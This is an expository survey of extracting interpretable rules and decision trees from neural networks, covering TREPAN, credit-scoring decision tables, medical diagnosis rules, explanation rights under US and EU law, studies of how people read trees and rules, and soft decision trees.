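| Task | Nodes, TREPAN | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, ID2-of-3 | Symbols, TREPAN | Symbols, C4.5 | Symbols, ID2-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 48.8 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 11.2 | 47.5 |
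| Protein coding | 10.0 | 155.0 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 | 455.3 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.1 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 77.3 |

On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's tree had 10 nodes and C4.5's had 155. If the conditions inside each test are also counted, TREPAN's tree had 36 symbols, compared with 155 for C4.5's. On the other three tasks, TREPAN's trees had at least as many symbols as C4.5's, and on promoters about twice as many.

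Counting symbols may still understate how hard these tests are to read. Craven's thesis shows a protein-coding tree from a later run with only two tests. The first requires at least 11 of 13 conditions on which three-letter DNA words occur in the sequence, and the second requires at least 14 of 28. Writing the second test as plain conjunctions would take about 40 million rules. Three of the 13 conditions in the first test check for the absence of the words that end a protein, which makes biological sense. But a sequence can fail any two of the 13 and still pass, so one containing such a word can go on to the second test. A reader could easily mistake those three conditions for requirements.

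### Scaling

The paper concludes that TREPAN scales well to large networks and to problems with many features. The largest problem in its experiments had 64 features, and no network had more than 40 hidden units. The protein-coding network had 64 inputs, 40 hidden units and one output, for a total of 2,641 weights and biases.

In his thesis, Craven added a task of predicting the stress of letters in English words, and he extracted trees from ensembles of twenty networks that diagnosed faults in telephone lines. The ensembles averaged about 10,800 weights and biases, and TREPAN's fidelity to them was 89.3%. Craven acknowledges that these experiments test scalability only indirectly. None of them enlarges the network or the number of features while keeping the task the same.

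TREPAN should cope with large networks because it queries the network without using its internal structure, so a bigger network only makes each query slower. A large number of features is a greater problem. Craven shows that the work of splitting one node grows at most in proportion to *m*²*n*³*v*², where *m* is the number of examples at the node, *n* the number of features and *v* the largest number of values a feature can take. This is far better than the exponential growth of subset search, but the bound still rises steeply with the number of features. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, about 156 times as many as the protein-coding task, which makes the bound nearly four million times higher with *m* and *v* unchanged.

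A program that finishes in reasonable time can still return a poor copy of the network. For the word-stress task, Craven allowed up to 31 internal nodes and 10,000 examples per split. TREPAN reached 91.0% fidelity, but its accuracy was 83.9%, significantly lower than the 85.3% of an improved version of ID2-of-3 trained on the original labels. He attributes this largely to the size limit, since fidelity on that task kept rising as the tree grew. On promoters, extra nodes hardly helped, because the networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 positions and a small tree cannot test them all. The larger limits raised promoter fidelity from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the trees grew from about 24 symbols to 105.5, while C4.5 used 7. Craven also could not prove how much computation TREPAN needs to reach a given fidelity.

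### Implausible queries

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of the inputs it generates are impossible. Suppose a fifth of a bank's applicants are under 25 and a fifth have spent more than twenty years in their present job. Nobody belongs to both groups, but independent draws put an applicant in both 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. With ten unrelated pairs of features like this, about a third of all queries (1 − 0.96¹⁰) contain at least one impossible combination. The network labels these applicants too, although no training example constrained its output for them. TREPAN may then use some of its few nodes to copy the network's behavior on impossible applicants.

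The program partly corrects for this. At each new node, it checks whether the training examples differ significantly from those at the nearest node above that has its own estimates of the feature distributions. If they do, it makes new estimates. Below the test "under 25", for example, the applicants it generates would then have short careers. However, the program still generates two dependent features independently if no test on the path has separated them, and a node with few examples usually keeps the estimates from above.

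The sampling for m-of-n tests introduces a smaller error even where features are independent. Suppose 30% of applicants own a home, 60% have savings, and a path requires at least one of the two. Among real applicants who meet the requirement, 42% own a home. TREPAN first chooses which condition to make true, picking home ownership with probability one third and savings with probability two thirds. It then draws the other at its overall rate, so 53% of the applicants it generates own a home.

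Craven measured the value of queries by removing parts of the program and plotting fidelity against tree size on six tasks. When he drew query values uniformly instead of from the training distributions, fidelity fell considerably on heart disease, word stress and telephone faults. Without any queries, fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters and changed little on voting and protein coding, where the 20,000 examples were probably enough. The fresh estimates at each node made almost no difference on any task.

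On the telephone task, however, TREPAN's fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when it used no queries. Craven attributed this to the many known dependencies among the task's features, which meant that drawing each feature's value independently produced misleading samples. He suggested generating queries from a model of the dependencies, such as a Bayesian network, and later researchers developed other ways to keep artificial inputs close to real ones. The result also undermines the simple argument that a learner with an oracle never runs out of data, because more labels help only if the inputs resemble those the tree will be used on.

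### Currency and elevators

Until then, most inventors of extraction methods had applied them to networks they had trained themselves. Craven also obtained a network from Weigend and colleagues, who had built it to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, with no plan to extract rules from it. The network started with 69 features, including interest rates, stock indices and currency futures, and training pruned them to 20. It predicted the size of the next day's move, but Craven used TREPAN to model only whether it predicted a rise or a fall.

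The extracted tree had five internal nodes and 14 conditions, while C4.5 trained on the original data produced a tree with 103 nodes. On the last 216 days, which Weigend's group had set aside for testing, the network predicted the direction correctly on 133 days (61.6%), TREPAN's tree on 131 (60.6%), the improved ID2-of-3 on 128 (59.3%), and C4.5 and a rule that repeats the previous day's direction on 114 each (52.8%). None of the differences between methods was significant at the 5% level.

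Fidelity was about 80%. The tree's first test alone gave nearly this fidelity, and later tests did not improve it significantly. The first test requires five of ten conditions to hold, two of which are different thresholds on the same measure of the Swiss franc. Craven thought the 80% figure made the tree look worse than it was. The network's predictions clustered around zero, so a slight change in the inputs could turn a small predicted rise into a small predicted fall. He simulated trading on each model's predictions, with a small charge for every change of position, and the tree's profits closely followed the network's. The best ordinary tree earned about ten percentage points less. One run of 216 days is weak evidence about profits, but it suggests that the tree and the network agreed on most of the large moves.

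A second network that Craven borrowed supports his explanation more directly. Crites and Barto had trained it to decide whether an elevator in a simulated ten-storey building should stop at the next floor or continue. TREPAN's tree had four internal nodes and matched the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. The network rates both actions and chooses the higher-rated one, and Craven found that the two ratings were nearly equal in most of the cases where the tree and network disagreed. Fidelity counts these near-ties the same as disagreements in which the network rated one action much higher.

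### Other models and other queries

Because TREPAN needs only labels, it works on models other than networks. Researchers later tried it on credit data. People who worked on trees also wanted to replace accurate but unreadable models with a single tree. An ensemble of trees usually predicts better than one tree, but no one can follow hundreds of trees at once. In 1996 Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, and Shang proposed "born-again trees", single trees built to replace an ensemble.

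Krishnan (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, also used the network as the oracle but generated the queries with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate inputs, scores them, and produces new candidates by combining and altering the best. A selection step keeps a subset of the resulting prototypes, and a standard learner such as ID3 or C5.0 (relatives of C4.5) builds the tree from them.

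This separates querying the network from building the tree. Any existing learner can build the tree, and the user can inspect the prototypes beforehand. But the learner works from a fixed set of examples, so its lower nodes can run short of data, as they do with ordinary training sets. TREPAN can instead query the network for another thousand labels at the node where it needs them.

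## Rules for credit decisions and medical diagnosis

Lending and medicine became the standard applications of rule extraction partly because people in both fields have to justify their decisions. A bank must give an applicant a reason for refusing a loan, and a doctor may have to defend a diagnosis to a patient or colleague. The data in both fields also suit the methods. A credit file or patient record is a fairly small table with named columns, so a reader can understand a condition such as "client for three years or less", which would not be true of a condition on one pixel of an X-ray.

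Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) observed in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* that lenders often failed to integrate credit-scoring models into their decisions, even when the models came from powerful algorithms. They thought one main reason was that what the models had learned was hard to put into a form people could interpret and check.

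### Turning credit rules into a table

Their paper builds on Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003), in *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*. Setiono was also one of the two inventors of the method that prunes a network and then rounds its hidden units. The group worked with the public German credit data and two private datasets, one of which, Bene1, came from a major financial institution in the Benelux countries. It has 3,123 records and 33 inputs. The rules extracted from the Bene1 network label an applicant "bad" in five cases and "good" in all others:

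1. Savings of at most €12.40, a loan for cash over more than 12 months, and a client for three years or less.
2. Savings of at most €12.40, a loan for cash over more than 12 months, and no property.
3. Savings of at most €12.40, a loan for cash, no property, a client for three years or less, and an income above €719.
4. The same as rule 3, but with a loan for a second-hand car.
5. Savings of at most €12.40 and work in "sector C" of the economy.

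Only seven of the 33 inputs appear. Mues and colleagues describe the accuracy of such rule sets on independent test data as very high.

A list like this is awkward to use on a particular applicant, because an officer has to check every rule to conclude that none applies. The group therefore rewrote the rules as a decision table. Their example uses three yes/no conditions: whether the applicant owns property, has been a client for more than three years, and has high savings. The full table has eight columns. Neighbouring columns with the same outcome can merge when they differ in only one condition, which leaves five. Putting savings first shrinks the table to four columns, because high savings alone determines the outcome. The order of the conditions therefore affects the table's size, much as the choice of the first test affects the size of a decision tree.

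The Bene1 rules involve six conditions with two states each and one, the purpose of the loan, with three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Mues and colleagues tried every order of the conditions and found a table with 14 columns that always gives the same answer as the rules. The German credit table shrank from 6,600 columns to 11. The Bene1 table appears below turned on its side, with a dash where a condition doesn't matter.

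| | Savings | Sector | Purpose | Term (months) | Client (years) | Property | Income | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≤ €12.40 | C | – | – | – | – | – | bad |
| 2 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 | ≤ 3 | yes | – | good |
| 3 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 | ≤ 3 | no | ≤ €719 | good |
| 4 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 | ≤ 3 | no | > €719 | bad |
| 5 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | ≤ 12 | > 3 | – | – | good |
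| 6 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 | ≤ 3 | – | – | bad |
| 7 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 | > 3 | yes | – | good |
| 8 | ≤ €12.40 | other | cash | > 12 | > 3 | no | – | bad |
| 9 | ≤ €12.40 | other | car | – | ≤ 3 | yes | – | good |
| 10 | ≤ €12.40 | other | car | – | ≤ 3 | no | ≤ €719 | good |
| 11 | ≤ €12.40 | other | car | – | ≤ 3 | no | > €719 | bad |
| 12 | ≤ €12.40 | other | car | – | > 3 | – | – | good |
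| 13 | ≤ €12.40 | other | other | – | – | – | – | good |
| 14 | > €12.40 | – | – | – | – | – | – | good |

An officer reads the table from left to right. For an applicant in row 12, the officer needs to ask only four questions and can skip term, property and income. An expert can also use the table to check that every possible applicant gets exactly one answer.

Two things in this table would probably worry a credit manager. First, rows 3 and 4 describe people who differ only in income, and the one who earns more is the bad risk. Rows 10 and 11 repeat the pattern. Perhaps the bank had lent to very few low earners and chosen them carefully, or perhaps extraction introduced the pattern. The table doesn't show which, but the manager could give the network the same applicant at two incomes and compare the outputs. Second, row 14 classifies anyone with more than €12.40 in savings as a good risk.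 The threshold probably separates people who use a savings account from those who don't, but an applicant who knew about it could deposit €13. Both problems would have been hard to spot in the network's weights.

Rows 2 to 5 have the same outcomes as rows 9 to 12, for the same reasons. This block appears twice in a table or a tree. Mues and colleagues also drew the rules as a decision diagram, a tree whose branches can rejoin, so the block appears only once. This reduced the Bene1 model from 12 internal nodes to nine. On the German data, the tree and the diagram both had eight.

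### Medical rules and mimic models

Breast-cancer diagnosis was a common medical test for extraction methods. Nicolaus Copernicus University's *Logical rules extracted from data* lists results by Duch and colleagues on a dataset of about 700 cases, with features of the sampled cells as inputs. Their best rules, from a specially trained network, classified 99.0% of the cases correctly, compared with 96.0% for C4.5, a difference of about 20 patients. Duch's group used the whole dataset to find its rules, so the 99.0% measures how well they fit known cases and may overstate their accuracy on new patients.

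A second set of eight rules from the same group is closer to what a clinic might want. Each rule sets limits on three to five features. The rules were correct on every case they covered, but they left 51 cases (7.3%) without a diagnosis. A hospital could send those patients to a specialist and use the rules for the rest, but it would have to check that the rules are as accurate on patients whose data wasn't used to build them.

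Hospital records are often harder to handle than this because they contain measurements taken over time. Che and colleagues, in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (2015), trained gradient-boosted trees to mimic deep networks, including an LSTM, a network that reads its input as a sequence. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by those before it, and adds up their scores. Like an extracted tree, a mimic model learns from the network's outputs. If two patients both died and the network had given them risks of 0.55 and 0.95, their outcomes are identical, but the tree learner can use the network's outputs to recognize the second case as much clearer.

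Che and colleagues reported what they called preliminary results, in which the mimic models performed as well as the deep networks or better on one real-world dataset. These results serve Zhou's aim of getting a better model more than his aim of explaining the network. Che's group displayed the individual trees that mattered most for a prediction task, with a score at each leaf, but a patient's prediction still depends on the whole ensemble. They left extracting decision rules from the mimic models to future work. Later researchers, using data on sepsis and HIV patients, tried to train the network itself so that one small tree could copy it.

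### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining an opaque model after the fact perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. She wanted designers to build interpretable models from the start.

Her argument applies to extracted trees. If a tree gives a different decision from the network for some applicants, it explains the network's decisions on them incorrectly, and a lender should not use it to justify those decisions. If the tree always matches the network, the lender could use the tree and discard the network, although an exact copy can be hard to read, as the full NN2Rules list was.

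Rudin also claims that an interpretable model trained directly on the data is often just as accurate, so lenders and hospitals would lose little by using one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

In experiments from the 1990s, C4.5, which learns a tree directly from the data, was a poor substitute for the network on Craven's heart disease data but did as well as the extracted rules on splice junctions. Other readable models trained directly on the data, such as short scoring formulas and trees from better learners, can do better than C4.5. A lender can only find out whether one of them could replace its network by training a few on its own data and comparing them with the network.

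The objection is much weaker when the extracted model makes the decisions. A bank that scores applicants with the 14-row table is using an interpretable model, and the network was only used to build it. To a refused applicant, it matters only whether the table is accurate and fair, not whether it matches the network.

Outside auditors cannot replace the model they are examining, but they can easily find some of the errors that worry Rudin. Suppose a network refuses 4,500 of 10,000 applicants, and a tree extracted from it disagrees on 500 applicants, 250 of whom the network refused. For those 250, the tree's path ends in "lend", so it doesn't explain the refusal. Auditors can identify these people by running both models on every applicant, and someone can then review their cases separately. Errors are harder to find among the other 4,250 refusals, where the tree and the network agree but may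 rely on different features, as in the earlier example of postcode and income.

### Reasons for refusal in United States law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to specific reasons, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed how this duty applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, it held lenders who use machine learning in any part of their credit decisions to the same duty as other lenders. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample forms for these notices.

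Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn while the bureau reviewed its guidance, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Withdrawing guidance does not amend a statute or regulation, so the duty to give reasons remains, but lenders no longer have the bureau's official statement that the duty applies to complex models in the same way.

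A path through an extracted tree resembles an adverse-action notice. For row 8 of the Bene1 table, the reasons would be very low savings, a cash loan, a term of over a year and no property. If the bank decides with the table, those are its actual reasons and they probably satisfy the duty. If the network decides, they are only possible reasons, and the bank could test each one by changing only that feature and running the network again. For row 4, the path would also include an income above €719, which a bank would not want to give as a reason for refusing a loan.

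### The right to an explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case on this phrase began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. Yet the score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

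The Vienna court that had to enforce her right asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation against other results, which amounts to a small fidelity test.

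In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, set a different standard. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*, quotes the court as saying that a national court could find such information sufficient in a profiling case.

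An extracted tree seems well suited to the second half of this standard because a single path is short and uses named features, and the rows next to it show which changes would reverse the decision. For example, an applicant in row 8 could learn that owning property would have led to approval. Giving the applicant an entire tree of several hundred nodes would probably fail in the same way as giving them a formula.

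The words "actually applied" are a problem for extracted trees, because a tree with 95% fidelity describes a slightly different procedure from the network that makes the decision. The judgment sets no acceptable rate of disagreement. A careful lender would use the tree to find changes that might reverse a refusal, then run the network on each altered application before telling the applicant anything. The explanation would then be true of the network, even if the tree is wrong elsewhere. This method shows that a change would have reversed the decision, but it doesn't show which features the network relied on most.

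Companies that claim trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot make trade secrets a general ground for refusing access. An authority with access to the network could measure the fidelity of any tree a lender offered as an explanation. In March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to inform its members of the judgment.

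The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* summarises it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations from whoever uses a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, when the system's decisions significantly affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. The leasing trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The GDPR right already covers fully automated refusals, so Article 86 may matter most where a loan officer makes the final decision with a network's advice.

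The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that amending legislation published in July postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and the attached duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 seems to apply already because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. However, it depends on a classification that does not apply yet, so applicants may have trouble using it before December 2027. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would normally fall under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover.

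The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. A path through a tree can help, since an applicant can dispute a recorded income or a missing savings account. It is of little use to someone who suspects that the network treats a whole group unfairly, because they would also need to see how it treats other applicants.

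## Whether people understand extracted rules

A loan officer can use an extracted tree only if they can read it. Researchers have mostly judged readability by counting nodes, rules or conditions, because a program can compute these counts and weigh them against fidelity.

Two models of the same size can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, a decision tree with seven tests and eight leaves can be balanced, so that every applicant goes through three tests, or it can be a chain, in which each test settles the outcome for some applicants and sends the rest to the next test. If half of the remaining applicants leave the chain at each test, the average applicant goes through about two tests, but a few go through all seven.

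Counting rules or nodes misses other differences too. The ten rules for a 3-of-5 condition contain thirty conditions but only five features, whereas ten unrelated rules of the same length could involve thirty features. An m-of-n test counts as one node however many conditions it has, which is why Craven and Shavlik also counted symbols. Rules can also overlap. An applicant with a high income and a missed payment satisfies both "if income is above 30,000, lend" and "if there is a missed payment, refuse", and the reader has to know which rule takes priority.

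In a 2014 position paper, Freitas reviewed the many studies that define interpretability by model size and argued for considering other measures too. Elomaa had warned in 1994 that equating small models with comprehensible ones could produce models too simple to be either accurate or comprehensible.

### Tables, trees and rule sets

Some of the researchers behind the credit tables also tested the formats on business students who had no experience with any of them. Huysmans, Mues, Baesens and two colleagues published the experiment as *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), the students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans's team recorded the students'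 accuracy, response times and confidence.

In an experiment on credit scoring, students were most accurate with decision tables and preferred them to the other formats. The tables were "single-hit", meaning that exactly one column applies to each case. Piltaver and colleagues count the experiment among those in which larger models were harder to understand. Tables may have an advantage when students judge whether two models are equivalent, because two tables that list their conditions in the same order are easy to compare, while two equivalent trees can start with different tests and look very different.

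Tables are not the best format for every purpose. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1992 experiment in which people preferred trees to tables for games. It also cites a 2004 finding that people prefer trees without oblique splits. This gives some support to the usual assumption that a test on one feature is easier to read than a weighted sum.

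### Where the answer is in the tree

Piltaver and colleagues compared different trees in a single format. They used a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles, so that everyone would know the subject. Their survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 participants, 52 finished: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other IT specialists.

Most of the questions belonged to four tasks. People classified an animal, worked out which of its features would have to change to put it in another class ("explain"), checked a statement against the tree ("validate"), or looked for an unusual property within a class, such as flightlessness among birds ("discover").

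| Task | Mean time | Correct, everyone | Correct, experts | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 17.8 s | 97.6% | 99% | about 97% |
| Explain | 27.3 s | 87.7% | 96% | 83% |
| Validate | 15.9 s | 96.0% | same as students | same as experts |
| Discover | 25.9 s | 72.8% | 89% | 64% |

A refused applicant reading a path through a credit tree needs to know which changes would have reversed the decision, which is close to what the "explain" task tests. Students who had taken a data-mining course got this task wrong 17% of the time on small trees about animals. Applicants without that training would probably do worse.

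Question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer, had the strongest influence on difficulty. In 18 comparisons of classification questions that differed only in depth, people took significantly longer on the deeper question in 13 and rated it significantly harder in 16. Adding leaves also slowed people down, but mainly on nontrivial questions, because the branches elsewhere hardly matter when the answer is near the top of the tree.

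The result was different when people rated whole trees. Across the 11 trees, average difficulty had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with tree depth. The two results are compatible because people use trees in different ways. Path length is the better measure of the work for an officer who handles one applicant and follows a single path, while the number of leaves is better for an auditor, who has to read every branch. Piltaver and colleagues also tried a measure that adds up the branches a reader meets on the way to each leaf, weighted by the share of cases that end there. Its correlation was 0.94, slightly below that of the leaf count.

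On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points. They preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text version by 2.31 points, and meaningful names to random ones by 1.54. People were slower and less accurate when they checked statements containing a negation, and negation had a larger effect than added depth or leaves. Rules extracted from networks often contain negations, such as "no missed payment", but a count of conditions does not distinguish them from other conditions.

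### Longer rules and new concepts

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on which kind of complexity makes rules hardest for people to use. The researchers wrote rule sets by hand that determined either which food an invented alien would like or which medicine to give it. Participants had no prior beliefs about the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong.

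The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed to get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts. The table gives the extra time for each added element, estimated by regression from correct answers only.

| Added element | Range tested | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicine |
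|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 2 to 10 rules | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One term in each rule's conclusion | 2 or 5 terms | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more appearance of a relevant feature | 2 to 5 appearances | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

People therefore took 8 to 9 seconds longer with 10 rules than with 2, and about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of extra rules is less certain than that of concepts. Judging by the p-values, the effect of extra rules survives correction for multiple tests only in the medicine version, though the paper's text names the food version, probably by mistake.

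Lage and colleagues tested two ways of presenting a new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules. They either gave it a name and defined it on its own line, or wrote it out in full wherever it occurred. They expected names to help, but people were 8 to 13 seconds faster with the written-out version. The researchers suggest that the extra definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones.

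This matters for decompositional methods, which can either keep hidden units as intermediate conclusions or substitute their rules into one another until only input features remain. Substitution may make the rules easier to understand when there are few hidden units. But each named concept in the experiment appeared only twice, while a hidden unit can appear in dozens of rules, and writing out its definition each time would make those rules much longer.

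None of the kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the extra difficulty probably made them slower instead. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, the odds of a correct answer were lower for "what if" questions than for predictions, by 76% in the medicine version and 82% in the food version.

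### Predicting, finding errors and liking

Most of these tasks test whether a person can work out what a model will do, which Lage and colleagues call human-simulatability. Finding a model's errors also takes knowledge of the subject. Lage and colleagues give the example of a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone who could predict every output of this model would still miss the problem unless they knew something about asthma and pneumonia.

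Experiments about fictional aliens can't test whether people would spot errors in extracted rules, because they exclude outside knowledge by design. Lage and colleagues left tasks such as finding errors to future work. Piltaver's "discover" task comes closer, because people had to notice something odd in a tree. They did worse on it than on any other task, even though they knew from the question that something unusual was present, a hint that an auditor doesn't get.

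A person can also like an explanation without using the model any better. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan found in 2015 that overly detailed explanations from clinical decision software increased users' trust but made them rely on the software too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but lowered trust.

People may find longer rules more plausible because the extra conditions make a decision sound considered. For example, "refuse because savings are low" sounds more arbitrary than "refuse because savings are low, the applicant is a new client and owns no property". But the longer rule takes more work to apply and covers fewer people, and the network may not use the extra conditions.

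A recent experiment suggests how much a reader's own beliefs matter. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a tool that extracts a tree from a small network, lets the user edit it, and updates the network to match. The researchers tested it with 43 people from a university on three tasks, which were predicting income, house prices and heart disease from four or five features. All participants first saw guideline rules for each task. The researchers had derived these rules from different data than the network's, so the network and the guidelines partly disagreed.

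One group could only read the tree, another could write and edit rules by hand, and the third could also ask the program for improvements. Each person guessed the network's output on 20 cases per task, first without looking at the tree and then while looking at it. The table gives the share of correct guesses in that order.

| Task | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
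| Income | 66.6%, then 77.1% | 80.6%, then 87.5% | 81.4%, then 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6%, then 61.9% | 82.5%, then 89.6% | 80.6%, then 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5%, then 74.4% | 89.2%, then 92.8% | 84.4%, then 93.9% |

The trees had about 97% fidelity to the networks, so anyone who followed one step by step would have matched the network almost every time. Yet the read-only group, with the tree in front of them, matched it on only 62% of the houses. One participant in this group complained that parts of a tree made no sense because more bedrooms led to a low price. People may have trusted their own judgement when they disagreed with the tree, or they may have misread it. The experiment doesn't show which, but high fidelity and a small tree were not enough for this group to match the network reliably.

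Chen and colleagues attribute the success of the editing groups to active learning, the idea that people remember better what they produce themselves. Part of the gap probably arose because these groups were predicting a network that they had just changed to follow their own rules. On data like its original training data, the network was 78.9% accurate in the read-only group and 59.8% accurate in the group that edited by hand. On data that fitted the guidelines, it was 49.5% and 71.4% accurate, respectively. The people who edited by hand rated their understanding of the network's decisions at 1.69 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.31 for the readers. They did understand their network better, but it was no longer the network that the tree had originally described. A bank can let its staff change a model this way, but an outside auditor has to understand the model as it is.

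In an earlier round with 14 people, most preferred their own rules to the more accurate guideline rules. One participant said that focusing on accuracy made her use less logic. If users choose the extracted model that sounds right to them, they may reject the branches that show how the network differs from their expectations.

### How large a readable model can be

The experiments cover only small models. Piltaver's largest tree had 11 leaves, and on average people rated none of the trees as difficult. Lage's rule sets had at most ten rules, plus up to five definitions in a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 leaves to keep the task manageable. There is decent evidence that people who are comfortable with logical rules can follow a single case through a tree with about ten leaves or a set of about ten rules. There is much less evidence that they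 can understand the whole model, and these experiments provide none for a tree as large as C4.5's protein-coding tree, which has 155 nodes.

TREPAN's trees have around ten nodes, so they would meet this standard for node count. But neither Piltaver's trees nor Lage's rules contained m-of-n tests, so the results of those two studies don't show whether people can work with a test such as "at least 14 of these 28 conditions".

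The choice of participants can bias the results in either direction. Students did worse than experts on three of Piltaver's four tasks, so experiments on students may underestimate what trained professionals can do. Lage's results may overestimate what the public can do, because the practice questions screened out more than half of the recruits. Lage and colleagues thought the tasks were hard for laypeople, but also suspected that many had rushed to collect the payment. Huysmans's group used credit-scoring models and Chen's group included heart disease, but the participants were mostly students. Loan officers and cardiologists might read the same models differently.

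## Soft decision trees and neural decision forests

An ordinary decision tree sends each input down exactly one branch at every node. If a tree lends to everyone with an income above 30,000, raising the threshold to 30,001 changes almost no applicant's outcome, so a training method that works by small adjustments can't determine which way to move the threshold. CART, C4.5 and TREPAN avoid this by choosing their tests greedily. A soft decision tree sends each input down both branches, with a probability for each. Its output changes smoothly with every number in the tree, so gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can adjust all the nodes together.

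### Gates, paths and leaves

The idea goes back to Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, a memo that *Neural Computation* published a year later. They put a small "gating network" at each branching point of a tree and a linear model, the "expert", at each leaf. The gates blend the experts' outputs. Jordan and Jacobs used soft splits mainly to reduce variance. A hard split leaves each region with fewer examples, so the estimates there vary more from sample to sample. With a soft boundary, examples near the border influence the models on both sides.

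For a node with two branches, the gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum:

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *p* is the probability of the right branch and 1 − *p* that of the left. This is an oblique split with a blurred boundary. Large weights make the boundary sharp, and weights of zero give both branches probability 0.5 for every input. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the tree's output is the average of the leaves' outputs, weighted by the probabilities of reaching them. Most later soft trees replace the experts with a constant at each leaf.

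For example, a tree of depth two might score loan applicants on income *I* and debts *D*, both in tens of thousands. The root's total is *I* − 2*D*, the left child's is 0.5*I* − *D* − 1, and the right child's is *I* − *D* − 0.5. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 15,000 gets totals of 1, −0.5 and 2, so the three gates send them right with probabilities 0.731, 0.378 and 0.881.

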